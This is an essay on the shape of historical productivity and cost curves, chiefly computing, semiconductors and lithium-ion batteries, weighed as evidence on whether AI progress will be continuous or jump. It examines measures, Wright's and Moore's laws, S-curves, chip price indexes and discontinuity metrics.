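# Historical productivity curves and the case for discontinuous AI progress

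## What would count as a fast S-curve or a jump

Most manufactured things get cheaper over time, and many have long cost records. Economists and engineers plot the cost of a transistor, or the grain that one farm worker produces, against the year, and call the resulting line a productivity curve. Both sides in a dispute about how artificial intelligence (AI) will advance cite the shape of these curves as evidence. Some people expect a sudden jump from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Others expect progress that may be very fast but stays continuous, so that each year's systems are a recognisable extension of last year's. A burst in AI would not be unusual if most industries improved in short bursts, but it would need some special explanation if most improved by a steady percentage for decades.

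A short version of the disagreement appears in the comments under Ben Garfinkel's 2020 Effective Altruism Forum post, *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* Garfinkel tested the claim that, from the Neolithic Revolution until the twentieth century, the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the world economy. He found very little empirical support for it and thought that a one-off transition around the Industrial Revolution fitted the evidence at least as well.

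In the comments, the discussion turned to individual industries. One commenter's model was that most industries start with "fast s-curve like growth, then plateau, then often decline". Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had also commented on Garfinkel's draft, replied that he did not know exactly what that meant. He thought most modern industries showed fairly continuous productivity improvement over decades or centuries. He gave semiconductors and AI as the examples he knew best, and added manufacturing, agriculture, batteries and construction costs. Industries with a fast S-curve in productivity seemed exceptional to him, and he asked which ones the commenter had in mind.

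A third commenter sided with Christiano and supplied references, including price series for chemicals with exponential trends lasting more than 30 years. The first commenter looked at some of the graphs in those references and thought many of them seemed "pretty S-curve shaped", but admitted that this was eyeballing and that somebody would have to run real regressions. The two read the graphs differently partly because nobody in the thread had specified what the vertical axis should measure, what an S-curve would look like on it, or what would count as fast.

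### What the vertical axis measures

Unit cost is the cost of one unit of a product or service, adjusted for inflation and, where possible, for quality. Firms rarely publish their costs, so researchers usually use prices instead. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) tested cost forecasts on 51 products and technologies, using proxies for cost.

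A price can fall because the seller's markup shrinks, even if production hasn't improved. If a firm with a unit cost of 100 cuts its price from 150 to 110 when a competitor enters the market, the price falls by 27% but the unit cost stays the same. Unit cost can also fall without any improvement in production, because input prices change. If materials make up 60% of unit cost and their price halves, unit cost falls by 30%. Quality changes usually have the opposite effect and make progress look smaller than it is. If a battery costs the same as last year's but lasts twice as long, its cost per year of service has halved, but a series of prices per battery shows no change.

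The first commenter argued that many industries get cheaper because their suppliers do, without substantially improving their own methods, and that the right test would hold inputs constant. The third commenter doubted that input prices mattered much for semiconductors or agriculture, and noted that some of the manufacturing trends measured output per hour of work, which depends less on outside prices.

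Output per worker (goods produced per worker or per hour, also called labour productivity) avoids the price problem, but it leaves out the cost of machines. If ten people make 100 chairs a day, and the owner buys machines that let five people make the same number, output per worker doubles. But making a chair may cost almost as much as before, because the owner also has to pay for the machines.

Total factor productivity is output relative to all inputs combined: capital, labour, land and materials. In its simplest form, with output $Y$, capital $K$, labour $L$ and capital's share of costs $\alpha$, it is

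$$A = \frac{Y}{K^{\alpha} L^{1-\alpha}}.$$

This is the closest standard statistic to what the first commenter wanted, since more machines or more workers raise the denominator as well as the numerator. Its weakness is that $A$ is a residual, so it includes the effect of anything the statistician fails to count among the inputs. For example, a factory that runs at half capacity in a recession shows a fall in total factor productivity, even though its workers know how to run it as well as before.

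Another measure is technical performance, a physical quantity such as speed, energy stored per kilogram or transistors per chip. It is attractive for long series because it needs no correction for inflation or markups, but it doesn't measure cost. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of possible jumps in past technology by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, includes an extreme example. Nuclear weapons brought about 7,000 years' worth of progress in energy per weight of explosive with no clear gain in cost-effectiveness, though the evidence on cost-effectiveness is weak. A jump in one of these measures therefore doesn't guarantee a jump in another, and the dispute between Christiano and the other commenter was about productivity.

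### Three formulas

The generalised Moore's law is the claim that a technology's unit cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each year. The name extends an observation about computer chips to technology at large. With starting cost $C_0$ and a constant $\mu$,

$$C(t) = C_0 e^{-\mu t}.$$

The cost falls by a fraction $1 - e^{-\mu}$ every year. If $\mu = 0.105$, it falls 10% a year and halves about every six and a half years. Plotted over time on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, the cost follows a straight line.

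Wright's law goes back to a 1936 study of aeroplane production and puts experience in the place of time. If $X$ is cumulative production (every unit ever made) and $C_1$ the cost of the first unit, then

$$C = C_1 X^{-w}.$$

Each doubling of $X$ cuts the cost by the same fraction, $1 - 2^{-w}$, called the learning rate. With $w = 0.32$, it is about 20%.

The two laws often give the same curve. If cumulative production grows exponentially, as $X = e^{rt}$, substituting this into Wright's law gives $C = C_1 e^{-wrt}$, which is the generalised Moore's law with $\mu = wr$. Lafond and colleagues find that cumulative production in their data mostly follows a fairly smooth exponential, so we can seldom tell from the data whether time or experience is lowering costs. They also list factors that neither formula includes, such as economies of scale, input prices and research spending. Causation may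 also run the other way, since a cheaper product sells more and so adds to cumulative production.

The difference matters when the growth rate of production changes. Suppose that a product has a 20% learning rate and that its cumulative production doubles every four years, so its cost falls by 5.4% a year. Demand then surges, and cumulative production doubles every year for five years before returning to its old growth rate. During the surge, cost falls by 20% a year. Plotted against time, cost shows a burst of fast progress with slow progress before and after. Plotted against cumulative production on log scales, it follows a single straight line, because the technology's learning rate stayed at 20% throughout.

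The logistic curve is the standard formula for an S-curve, a curve that rises slowly, then fast, then slowly again. For a performance measure $P$ that starts at $P_0$, grows at an initial rate $r$ and has a ceiling $K$,

$$P(t) = \frac{K}{1 + \left(\frac{K}{P_0} - 1\right) e^{-rt}}.$$

While $P$ is far below $K$, this is almost exactly $P_0 e^{rt}$. With a ceiling of 1,000, a starting value of 1 and a rate of 0.4 a year, the two compare as follows.

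| Year | Pure exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Logistic below exponential by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.4 | 7.3 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 54.6 | 51.8 | 5% |
| 15 | 403 | 288 | 29% |
| 20 | 2,981 | 749 | 75% |

After ten years, performance has risen about fiftyfold and the gap between the logistic and the exponential is 5%, well within the error of most historical price series. The ceiling is just as hard to detect, since raising it from 1,000 to 10,000 only moves the logistic value in year 10 from 51.8 to 54.3. Fitting an S-curve to the first decade of such data will always produce an estimate of the ceiling, but small errors in the data will change that estimate greatly.

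In some well-known cases, forecasters have repeatedly predicted too early that a trend would level off. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes United Nations projections that showed birth rates levelling off when they in fact kept falling, and energy forecasts that repeatedly showed solar power's growth about to stop. For a process that nobody understands, the post recommends expecting the trend to last about as long again as it already has. That is sensible when nothing is known about the limit, but engineers know something about the limits of many industrial processes. The post itself grants that a good engineer could have worked out roughly where a given kind of aircraft engine would reach its limit.

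A logistic curve is S-shaped only on ordinary axes, which probably explains some of the confusion over graphs. Its percentage growth is fastest at the start (49% a year in the example above) and slows from then on, so on a log scale it is a straight line that bends into a plateau, with no slow beginning. A plain exponential on ordinary axes rises slowly for a long time and then steeply, although its percentage growth rate never changes. In an industry with a real burst of productivity growth, the percentage growth rate must be slow, then fast, then slow again, which produces an S on a log scale.

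### How a stack of S-curves becomes a straight line

Christiano and the first commenter could both be right about the same industry. Suppose a technology improves in ten-year generations, each of which multiplies performance by ten. Within a generation, performance grows 5% a year for three years while engineers struggle with the new design, 65% a year for four years as they get it to work, and 5% a year for three more years while they polish it.

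| Year | Performance | Yearly growth since the row above | Steady 26% a year would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | | 1 |
| 3 | 1.16 | 5% | 2.0 |
| 7 | 8.6 | 65% | 5.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 5% | 10 |
| 13 | 11.6 | 5% | 20 |
| 17 | 86 | 65% | 50 |
| 20 | 100 | 5% | 100 |

In yearly data this looks like a staircase. After four generations performance has reached 10,000, and a graph of those 40 years on a log scale looks like a nearly straight line with a slope of 26% a year. The actual curve never differs from the straight line by more than a factor of about 1.7, or about 6% of the graph's height. People who work in the industry therefore remember separate steps, even though the 40-year series looks like steady growth.

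Airspeed records are a real example of this. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes them as three or four generations of engine, from propellers through turbojets to ramjets, each of which improved until it neared its limits and gave way to something better. The last generation reached about 3,500 km/h. Nobody had enough reason to pay for the next one, and the record has stood since. A stack of S-curves therefore does not guarantee a straight line, because each new generation has to arrive roughly on time.

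It also has to be of roughly the usual size, and the two views differ on this point. The first commenter suspected that S-curves nest inside one another and that their sizes vary enormously, so that a handful of them account for most of the total change. In the example, this could mean that three of the four generations only double performance, while the second multiplies it by 1,000. The total after 40 years is then 8,000, close to the earlier 10,000, but the graph has one huge step that stays visible however far you zoom out. Everyone in the thread could accept that there are steps, so the question for the industrial record is how large they are relative to each other.

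### Adoption has a ceiling, productivity need not

Many of the S-curves in textbooks are adoption curves, which show the share of users or producers who have taken up a technology. A famous example is the spread of hybrid corn among American farmers. An adoption curve has to flatten because it cannot pass 100%. Christiano agreed that adoption was more likely to follow an S-curve for this reason, but thought productivity was the better analogy for growth rates. Output per worker and unit cost also have physical limits, but these may be very far off, and the curves need not flatten within the period the data cover.

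The two get mixed up because average productivity depends on adoption. Suppose workers using an old method make one unit an hour and workers using a new method make three. If a share $s$ of the workforce uses the new method, average output is $1 + 2s$ units an hour. If $s$ rises from 10% to 90% in ten years, average output rises from 1.2 to 2.8, or 8.8% a year, with much slower growth before and after. The industry's productivity then follows an S-curve even though neither method improved. Christiano described something similar for whole economies, where an aggregate can look discontinuous when a small group grows much faster than everybody else and then becomes a large part of the total.

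A productivity S-curve of this kind is still a real gain, and consumers get cheaper goods. But its height depends on how much better the new method was when it appeared, and it ends once everyone has switched, so it counts as diffusion rather than a burst of invention.

### Jumps, slopes and years ahead of trend

A discontinuity is a single step far above what the earlier trend predicted. A change of slope is a lasting change in the yearly rate of improvement without a jump in the level. A technology can have either one alone. AI Impacts found a change of slope in land speed records around the first jet-propelled cars, when the pace of improvement rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year. But no single record was more than ten years ahead of the linear trend across all records.

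The first commenter said that industries might move continuously in the mathematical sense, but with "large positive and negative changes in the derivative of the growth". An industry with no discontinuities could support this claim, so counting jumps does not settle the dispute.

To measure a jump, AI Impacts calculates how many years ahead of trend the progress arrived. It divides the size of the change by the earlier yearly rate, then subtracts the number of years the change took. In its example, a quantity that has been growing by 2 units a year rises from 600 to 800 in five years. At the old rate, that rise would have taken 100 years, so the new level arrived 95 years ahead of trend. AI Impacts calls progress more than 10 years ahead of trend a moderate discontinuity, and progress at least 100 years ahead a large one.

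The measure works for ships, bridges and microchips alike, but it depends heavily on what the analyst takes the earlier trend to have been. If the growth of 2 on 600 is treated as a third of a percent a year rather than a fixed amount, the same step comes out 81 years ahead, not 95. The choice of trend can matter much more. The steamship *Great Eastern* was around 400 years ahead of the trend in ship size if earlier growth is taken as exponential, with Royal Navy warships as the yardstick. Against a hyperbolic trend, in which the percentage growth rate itself rises as ships get bigger, AI Impacts put it only 11 or 13 years ahead, depending on the measure of size.

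Even the usual assumption that productivity grows by a constant percentage is open to dispute. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, finds that total factor productivity across many countries and periods has grown linearly, with each year adding a fixed amount $b$, so that $A_{t+\tau} = A_t + b\tau$. Most growth theory instead assumes $A_{t+\tau} = A_t(1+g)^{\tau}$. Productivity that starts at 1 and gains 0.02 a year grows by 2% in the first year and by 1% in the fifty-first. The annual gain is unchanged, but an economist who expects exponential growth will report that growth has halved. Philippon's result concerns national economies and does not carry over to single technologies, whose costs often do fall by a steady percentage. Still, it is a reason to doubt any plateau that shows up only as a gentle decline in percentage growth.

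Gaps in the data can also create apparent jumps, and the choice of baseline changes how large the same progress looks. In the stack of S-curves above, a year of 65% growth after years at 5% equals 10.3 years of progress at the earlier rate. That puts it 9.3 years ahead of trend, just short of the threshold for a discontinuity. If only the figures for years 3 and 7 had survived, the growth between them would look like a single jump 37 years ahead of trend. Measured against the long-run rate of 26%, a year of 65% growth is only slightly more than one year ahead.

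### The working test

Neither side in the exchange gave a threshold, so this reference uses its own test for the cases that follow. A productivity or unit-cost curve counts as a fast S-curve if, for some stretch, its yearly percentage rate of improvement is at least three times the rates both before and after, all within about 20 years. The factor of three and the 20-year window are judgement calls. A lower factor would let in ordinary swings in material prices, and a much longer window would let in any industry that once improved quickly for half a century. The staircase in the example passes easily, with rates of 5%, 65% and 5%. The product with the demand surge also passes, with rates of 5.4%, 20% and 5.4%. A plain logistic curve fails because it has no slow start in percentage terms. An industry that speeds up and stays fast also fails, because it counts as a change of slope instead.

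Each case gets the same four measurements, again this reference's own choice:

1. The yearly rate of improvement before, during and after the fastest period.
2. The largest step, in years of earlier progress.
3. The cause, as far as historians or economists have established one.
4. Whether a plateau followed.

The third criterion is needed because the rates alone cannot distinguish a better process from wartime orders, a collapse in markups or the spread of an existing method. A return to the old rate is enough to meet the fourth criterion, but that is a much weaker levelling off than the plateau in the first commenter's model, where improvement more or less stops.

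## Semiconductors

Christiano named semiconductors as one of the two industries he knew best. A semiconductor is a material, such as silicon, whose conductivity engineers can control. A transistor is a tiny switch made from such a material, and a chip holds many transistors on one piece of silicon. Chips date only from about 1960, but people paid for arithmetic long before that, so the cost curve for computing goes back much further than the one for transistors.

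### From clerks to electronic machines

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, estimated the speed and cost of 253 computing devices, starting from a clerk working by hand. His unit of speed is roughly the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds. The cost covers owning and operating the machine, assuming it runs 2,000 hours a year.

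No single test suits both an adding machine and a modern PC, so Nordhaus chained several together: addition times for the oldest machines, formulas based on memory and calculation time for early computers, and suites of test programs for recent ones. Errors could accumulate in a chain that covers a factor of more than a trillion, so a colleague checked the result by running a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a Dell PC. The PC was 470 billion times as fast as a person, reasonably close to the chained index's figure of 410 billion.

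| Period | Median speed (by hand = 1) | Cost of a fixed amount of computing (2006 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 1 | 458 |
| Late 19th century | 6.5 | 146 |
| 1900–1939 | 18 | 92 |
| 1940s | 1,670 | 26 |
| 1950s | 118,000 | 0.76 |
| 1960s | 2.9 million | 0.034 |
| 1970s | 75 million | 0.00059 |

(The printed table has $76.40 for the 1950s, but the growth rates that Nordhaus calculates from it only work with $0.76, so the printed figure is probably a misprint.)

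Until the 1940s, computing improved by around 3% a year, which Nordhaus thinks was probably close to the average for the whole economy. His statistical test dates the shift to much faster improvement to 1944, although it cannot distinguish that year from neighbouring years with much confidence. In his regression, the cost of computing fell by 0.6% a year before 1945, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and by 36% a year in the following decade.

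That is clearly a change of slope. Whether there was also a jump is harder to say. The regression can't show one, because Nordhaus fits a line that can change slope at chosen dates but must stay continuous. The medians in the table are more informative. Median speed rose 94-fold between 1900–1939 and the 1940s, which would have taken about 190 years at the earlier rate of 2.4% a year. It took roughly 24 years, which put speed about 165 years ahead of trend.

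Cost fell only 3.6-fold over the same interval, because the new machines were fast but very expensive. This puts the 1940s between 9 and 91 years ahead of trend, depending on which part of the earlier record serves as the baseline. Even the lower figure may be too high. Nordhaus had reasonably reliable price and performance data for only 12 devices from before 1940, and estimates of an early machine's performance differ by up to a factor of three. An error of that size could account for nearly the whole drop in cost, but not for a 94-fold rise in speed. So speed probably jumped and changed slope at once, while unit cost changed slope, with at best weak evidence of a jump.

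The curve broke in the 1940s because engineers developed relays, vacuum tubes and the idea of a stored program within a few years of each other, around the start of the Second World War. Transistors replaced vacuum tubes in the 1950s and 1960s, and microprocessors arrived in 1971, but neither change caused a comparable break.

*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extends the curve past 2006, to 2022, with a different series. It follows Nordhaus's approach but uses the prices of processor chips, while he mostly used the prices of whole computers. The two papers express their rates in different kinds of logarithm, so the table converts both to ordinary yearly percentages.

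| Period | Yearly fall in cost, Nordhaus (computers) | Yearly fall in cost, Coyle and Hampton (processors) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | |
| 1945–1955 | 36% | |
| 1955–1965 | 35% | |
| 1965–1975 | 30% | |
| 1975–1985 | 19% | |
| 1985–1995 | 52% | |
| 1995–2006 | 46% | |
| 2000–2005 | | 36% |
| 2005–2015 | | 19% |
| 2015–2022 | | 3% |

The 1940s fail the test for a fast S-curve because the rate of progress didn't fall back near its pre-war level within 20 years. The period from 1985 to about 2005 comes close but doesn't quite pass. Computing costs fell by 19% a year before it, about 49% a year during it and 19% a year after it, a ratio of 2.5 when the test requires three. Expressed as computations per dollar, the same figures give growth of 24%, 97% and 23% a year, a ratio of about four, which would pass. But the burst alone lasted 20 years, and the burst and the slow periods on either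 side must together fit into about that much time. The result also depends on two series that are not strictly comparable.

No other industry seems to have come near these rates. Nordhaus compares computing with electricity. Relative to wages, the price of electricity fell by 6% a year in the half-century after its introduction, while the price of computer power fell by 47% a year over the six decades after the Second World War.

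### How shrinking produces a steady trend

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every year. Ten years later he revised this to every two years. Moore's law in this sense counts components and doesn't mention cost. Flamm (2021), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, supplies the missing step with an identity:

$$\text{cost per transistor} = \frac{\text{processing cost}}{\text{area of good silicon}} \times \frac{\text{area of silicon}}{\text{transistor}}.$$

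Chipmakers print circuits onto a thin disc of silicon, called a wafer, and cut it into chips. Every few years the industry moves to a new process generation, or node, in which the smallest printable feature is 30% narrower. The circuit shrinks in both length and width, so each transistor takes up $0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$ of its former area, and the same wafer holds about twice as many.

This would not help much if processing a square centimetre of silicon also became twice as expensive, and each node did raise processing costs. Larger wafers and better yields limited the increase. Many processing steps treat a whole wafer at once, so each move to larger wafers lowered the cost per square centimetre. Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. If a wafer costs $5,000 to process and holds 500 chips, a working chip costs $20 at a yield of 50% and about $11 at 90%. Between 1983 and 1998,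 processing costs rose by 5.5% a year per square centimetre of silicon, but more slowly per square centimetre of working chips.

With processing costs roughly flat, one node every three years halves the cost of a transistor every three years, a fall of 21% a year. One node every two years gives a fall of 29% a year. Successive nodes form the stack of S-curves described in the previous section, with steps of equal height at nearly equal intervals. A single node equals two or three years of progress at the usual rate, so even a factory that switched overnight would fall far short of the ten-year threshold for a discontinuity. The industry as a whole moves even more gradually. Flamm recalls a planning rule at the American industry's research consortium that a factory would upgrade to a new node at most twice before closing, so factories at several different nodes are running at any one time.

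Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, measured learning within individual chip generations. They used quarterly firm-level data on seven generations of DRAM, the standard computer memory, from 1974 to 1992, and found an average learning rate of 20%. A firm learned about three times as much from making one more chip itself as from a rival making one. Experience carried over poorly between generations, with spillovers in only two of the seven. Each new generation therefore started largely afresh on its learning curve. Its cost fell quickly at first, because cumulative output doubles in weeks or months early in production, and then fell more slowly.

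The curve was smooth partly because the industry planned its progress. Chipmakers and their suppliers published roadmaps that set the date and dimensions of each coming node, so that the makers of lenses, chemicals and test equipment could be ready at the same time. At a symposium reported in the National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004), Flamm suggested that Moore's law may have been a self-fulfilling prophecy.

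The gains also came from many sources, so if one slowed down, the others could make up for it. Randall Isaac of IBM told the same symposium that finer printing accounted for half of the increase in transistors per chip, better device and circuit design for a quarter, and larger chips for the remaining quarter. For the performance of whole computer systems, he attributed only 20% of the growth to the classic shrinking of transistors and 80% to many small improvements.

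Intel's figures for 2002 to 2014 show the cost of a transistor falling by 89%, or about 17% a year, because transistors shrank faster than processing costs rose. Area per transistor fell by 21% a year through five nodes, while the cost of processing each square millimetre rose by 5% to 8% a year. In the last step, that processing cost rose by 14% a year, so the cost per transistor fell more slowly. Intel had expected another increase in wafer size around 2012, but it never happened. Flamm finds it odd that the area per transistor shrank by exactly the same proportion at node after node, and suspects that Intel drew some of these numbers from a trend line. If so, they are poor evidence that each step was equally large.

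### Chip prices since the 1990s

Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, calculate that Intel introduced a new node every 2.9 years on average from 1971 to 1994 and every 1.9 years from 1994 to 2014. By the arithmetic above, the shorter interval should have raised the yearly fall in transistor costs from 21% to about 30%. Memory prices fell much faster. Flamm told the symposium that they dropped by 60% a year between 1995 and 1999, compared with a historical rate of about 40%. He thought that shorter product lives and unusually intense competition explained much of the difference, and that neither would last.

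If he was right, much of the late-1990s burst was not technological. *Why Are Semiconductor Price Indexes Falling So Fast?* raises the same doubt about processors, because Intel dominated that market and changes in its profit margins could have moved prices too. Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel warn more generally against treating swings in chip prices as changes in the pace of technological progress, even over fairly long periods.

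After about 2000, processor prices seemed to fall more slowly. The official American price index for processors fell by 48% a year from 2000 to 2004, 26% a year from 2004 to 2009 and only 6% a year from 2009 to 2013. Byrne and colleagues argue that most of this slowdown is a measurement error.

The official index uses matched models, meaning it tracks the price of the same chip from one period to the next. This works if sellers cut the prices of old chips when better ones come out. Until about 2001, Intel cut the price of every chip on its list within a year of launch, but it did so for only about 20% of chips launched after 2009. Suppose a chip costs $300 this year, and next year Intel launches one twice as fast for the same price without changing the old chip's list price. The matched-model index then records no change, although a buyer now gets twice the performance for the same money.

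Byrne and colleagues instead estimated how prices depend on performance. For each pair of adjacent years they fitted

$$\ln P = a + \beta \ln S + \delta D,$$

where $P$ is the price of a chip, $S$ its score on SPEC, a standard suite of test programs, and $D$ equals 1 in the second year and 0 in the first. The coefficient $\delta$ is then the change in price at a fixed level of performance. To avoid stale list prices, they used only those from a chip's first year on the market. Their index fell by 42%, 46% and 42% a year in the three periods. On this measure there was no slowdown at all before 2013.

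Flamm disagrees, having found a marked slowdown when he built his own index for Intel's desktop processors from their technical characteristics. He thinks the finding of an unchanged rate most likely comes from variables missing from the regression, since many of a chip's characteristics affect both its production cost and its performance. Byrne and colleagues reply that indexes like Flamm's give too much weight to clock speed, the number of basic steps a processor takes per second. Clock speeds stopped rising around 2004 because faster chips had become too hot, and Intel then raised performance by putting several processing units, or cores, on one chip. When Byrne and colleagues ran their own regression on technical characteristics, it showed almost no improvement in quality after 2004, which is hard to believe because the chips' test scores kept rising.

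Some of this disagreement disappears once we specify what we want to measure. New chips gained about 29% a year in performance between 2004 and 2013, while launch prices fell by about 11% a year from 2000 to 2013. Together, these rates imply that the price of a unit of performance fell by around 31% a year. The preferred index of Byrne and colleagues falls faster because $\beta$ rose from close to 1 in the first three pairs of years to between 2 and 4 in all the later ones. With $\beta$ at 2.6, a chip that is 29% faster is worth nearly twice as much in the regression. That is reasonable for a buyer who wants last year's performance at this year's price, but 31% is closer for someone who wants to know how much computation a dollar buys.

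The official index exaggerated the slowdown, probably by a lot, but performance growth did slow. Flamm finds that the SPEC scores of Intel's desktop processors rose by about 60% a year from 1995 to 2000, by a third a year from 2000 to 2004, and by 17% to 25% a year from 2005 to 2016. Byrne and colleagues report a similar slowdown in their own performance data. Many programs can't use multiple cores because their work can't be split into pieces that run side by side. Coyle and Hampton say that the fall in computing costs has slowed since the mid-2010s "but not earlier", yet their estimates show the yearly rate of decline dropping by about half after 2005.

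The slowdown is much harder to dispute after 2014. Intel took almost five years to introduce its next node. Firms that design chips but pay others to make them had complained since about 2012 that transistors were no longer getting cheaper, and Samsung's marketing director for contract manufacturing said that the cost per transistor had risen at its newest node. The cost of designing an advanced chip rose from under $30 million in 2004 to $270 million in 2014. Byrne and colleagues, whose data end in 2013, accepted that a longer cycle between nodes could slow the fall in prices.

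Coyle and Hampton find that the cost of computing fell by 3% a year from 2015 to 2022, but this probably overstates the levelling off. The figure averages four benchmarks, and on one of them the cost rose by 15% a year. On the other three, it fell by an average of about 9% a year. That is still very slow for an industry that had managed 30% or more for most of the time since the Second World War, and it is as close to a plateau as anything in the record of processors.

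### The research behind the curve

From the early 1970s until the mid-2010s, the number of transistors on a chip doubled roughly every two years. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues, 2020) estimates how much research this took. It divides the combined research spending of chipmakers and their equipment suppliers by the wage of skilled workers to get an effective number of researchers. By the end of the period studied, each doubling needed more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

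"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" defines research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. Growth held constant at about 35% a year while the number of researchers rose by nearly 7% a year, so research productivity must have fallen at about the same rate, halving about every ten years. If the industry had kept its research staff at the 1971 level and productivity had fallen just as far, growth would have dropped to about 2% a year. This overstates the loss, since a smaller staff would have advanced the technology more slowly, and productivity would presumably have fallen less because ideas get harder to find as the technology advances.

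The line on the log plot is therefore straight because two opposing exponentials cancelled. This did not happen entirely by chance, since firms used the roadmap to judge how fast they had to move, and a growing market for computers paid for the extra researchers. But nothing in the technology guaranteed it, and the smooth trend doesn't show what would happen if research effort suddenly grew much faster or stopped growing. People who cite Moore's law as evidence that progress is naturally continuous should probably add that investment was rising steadily.

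### Jumps in single components

The evidence so far averages over many chips. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) looks at individual specifications instead and finds much less smooth progress. "Punctuated equilibrium" is a term from evolutionary biology for long periods of stability broken by short bursts of change. The paper is the best recent evidence for the view of the first commenter on Garfinkel's post, who thought that bursts were normal.

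M'Hamdi and Jeong combined the catalogues of two large distributors of electronic parts, DigiKey and Mouser, into 1,739,040 product records. From these they chose 29 capabilities by hand, each a single number for one kind of part, such as the clock speed of memory chips. For each capability and year, they took the value that only the best 1% of that year's products reached, and defined the frontier as the best such value so far. They count a rise in the frontier of more than 26% from one year with usable data to the next as an advance, and an unbroken run of years with advances as an episode.

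Of the 63 episodes, 49 (77.8%) lasted a single year. The share stays between 72% and 83% for thresholds from 12% to a doubling. If the frontiers had smoothly followed Moore's law, doubling every two years, each would have grown 41% a year, exceeded the 26% threshold every year, and produced one long episode.

The other headline number needs more care. M'Hamdi and Jeong took three-year windows and calculated what share of the total gain, in logarithms, came in the first year:

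$$c = \frac{g_1}{g_1 + g_2 + g_3}.$$

Across 73 three-year windows, the first year supplied an average of 79.3% of the gain, compared with the 33% that perfectly steady growth would give. But every window began with an advance, so the first year's gain was large by construction, while the gains in the other two years could be any size. Suppose that a capability gains either 0.02 or 0.12 log units each year, decided by a coin toss. The first year supplies a third of the gain on average over windows that start in any year, and about half over windows that start with the larger gain, even though the process is the same. This selection cannot turn steady growth into 79.3%, and the real gains do seem to be uneven, but the figure overstates how uneven a typical three-year period would be.

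Gaps in the catalogues may have the same effect, because a year counts only if it has at least 40 products with a recorded value.

At the pace of Moore's law, a 26% improvement takes about eight months, so an "advance" here is much smaller than a discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense. In the median capability, only 1.46% of product records come within 75% of the frontier, so an advance at the frontier barely changes what most customers can buy. The catalogues don't record quantities sold, and M'Hamdi and Jeong did not study prices. Their result therefore concerns technical performance and is compatible with a smooth curve for unit cost. The average of 29 specifications can also rise steadily if they jump in different years.

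The rest of the study gives little reason to expect early warning of jumps. M'Hamdi and Jeong tried to forecast advances in a broader set of 204 capabilities, first from the frontier's own history and then with 20 extra indicators, such as the number of products and the strength of competition. The extra indicators made the forecasts worse in 15 of 19 test years. Once they allowed for slow changes in the overall rate, a long wait since the last advance did not clearly make the next one more likely.

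### AI chips and the memory shortage

As improvement in ordinary processors slowed, much of the demand for computing moved to graphics processing units, or GPUs. These chips were first used to draw images for video games, but since about 2010 researchers have increasingly used them for machine learning because they do many simple calculations at once. Coyle and Hampton find that the cost of computation on GPUs fell by about 28% a year from 2006 to 2015 and by 17% a year from 2015 to 2022. Even at the slower rate, GPUs improved several times as fast as ordinary processors.

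The overall cost trend in computing after 2015 then depends on how much computing ran on GPUs, and there are no good data on that. Coyle and Hampton tried several assumptions. If GPUs made up 1% of computing in 2006 and their share grew by 10% a year, the combined cost fell by only 4% a year after 2015. If the share grew by 30% a year, to about half by 2022, the cost fell by 17% a year. An analyst who had followed only the old technology would have reported a plateau and missed the new S-curve taking over from it.

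More recent estimates for AI hardware show somewhat faster improvement. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that hardware of a given performance and numerical precision became about 30% cheaper each year. That is close to the rate under Moore's law at its two-year pace, and well below the rates for computers between 1985 and 2005. Claims of faster GPU progress usually concern speed alone. Under Huang's law, for example, GPU performance doubles about every 13 months, but faster GPUs have also become more expensive.

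Memory prices have recently risen instead of falling. During 2025, memory orders for AI data centres exceeded supply, and manufacturers moved factory capacity towards the special memory that AI chips need, which left less for everything else. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Samsung's contract price for a 32-gigabyte memory module had risen 60% in two months, from $149 in September to $239. In February 2026 TrendForce, a market research firm, forecast that contract prices for conventional DRAM would nearly double in the first quarter.

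At the historical rate of decline of 40% a year, a 60% price increase wipes out about 11 months of progress, and a further doubling another 16. The setback is real for people buying computers, but Samsung did not get worse at making memory in two months, and the cost of producing a module can hardly have changed much. Most of the increase is probably markup, just as part of the rapid decline of the late 1990s probably came from competition that squeezed margins.

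## Lithium-ion batteries

Christiano's list also included batteries. A lithium-ion battery stores energy by moving lithium ions between two electrodes, the cathode and the anode. Factories make single cells and join them into packs, which can power a car or store electricity for the grid. The usual measure of unit cost is the price per kilowatt-hour (kWh) of storage capacity. A mid-sized electric car's battery holds around 60 kWh.

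### Cell prices since 1991

Lithium-ion cells went on sale in 1991. Published estimates of how fast their price fell ranged from 8.8% to 29% a year. In *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline*, Ziegler and Trancik (2020) traced the data to their original sources and collected 25 price series. From these they built two representative series, one for cylindrical cells and one for cells of all shapes. Prices in both fell by about 97% after 1991. Between 1992 and 2016, they fell by an average of 13% a year after inflation. That is faster than the 7.6% Ziegler and Trancik quote as the average for many other industries, but much slower than computing at its fastest.

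The earlier estimates disagreed partly because they covered different years and partly because some ignored inflation or compared the price of cylindrical cells with the production of all cells. One outlier came from a short series that covered only cells for cars.

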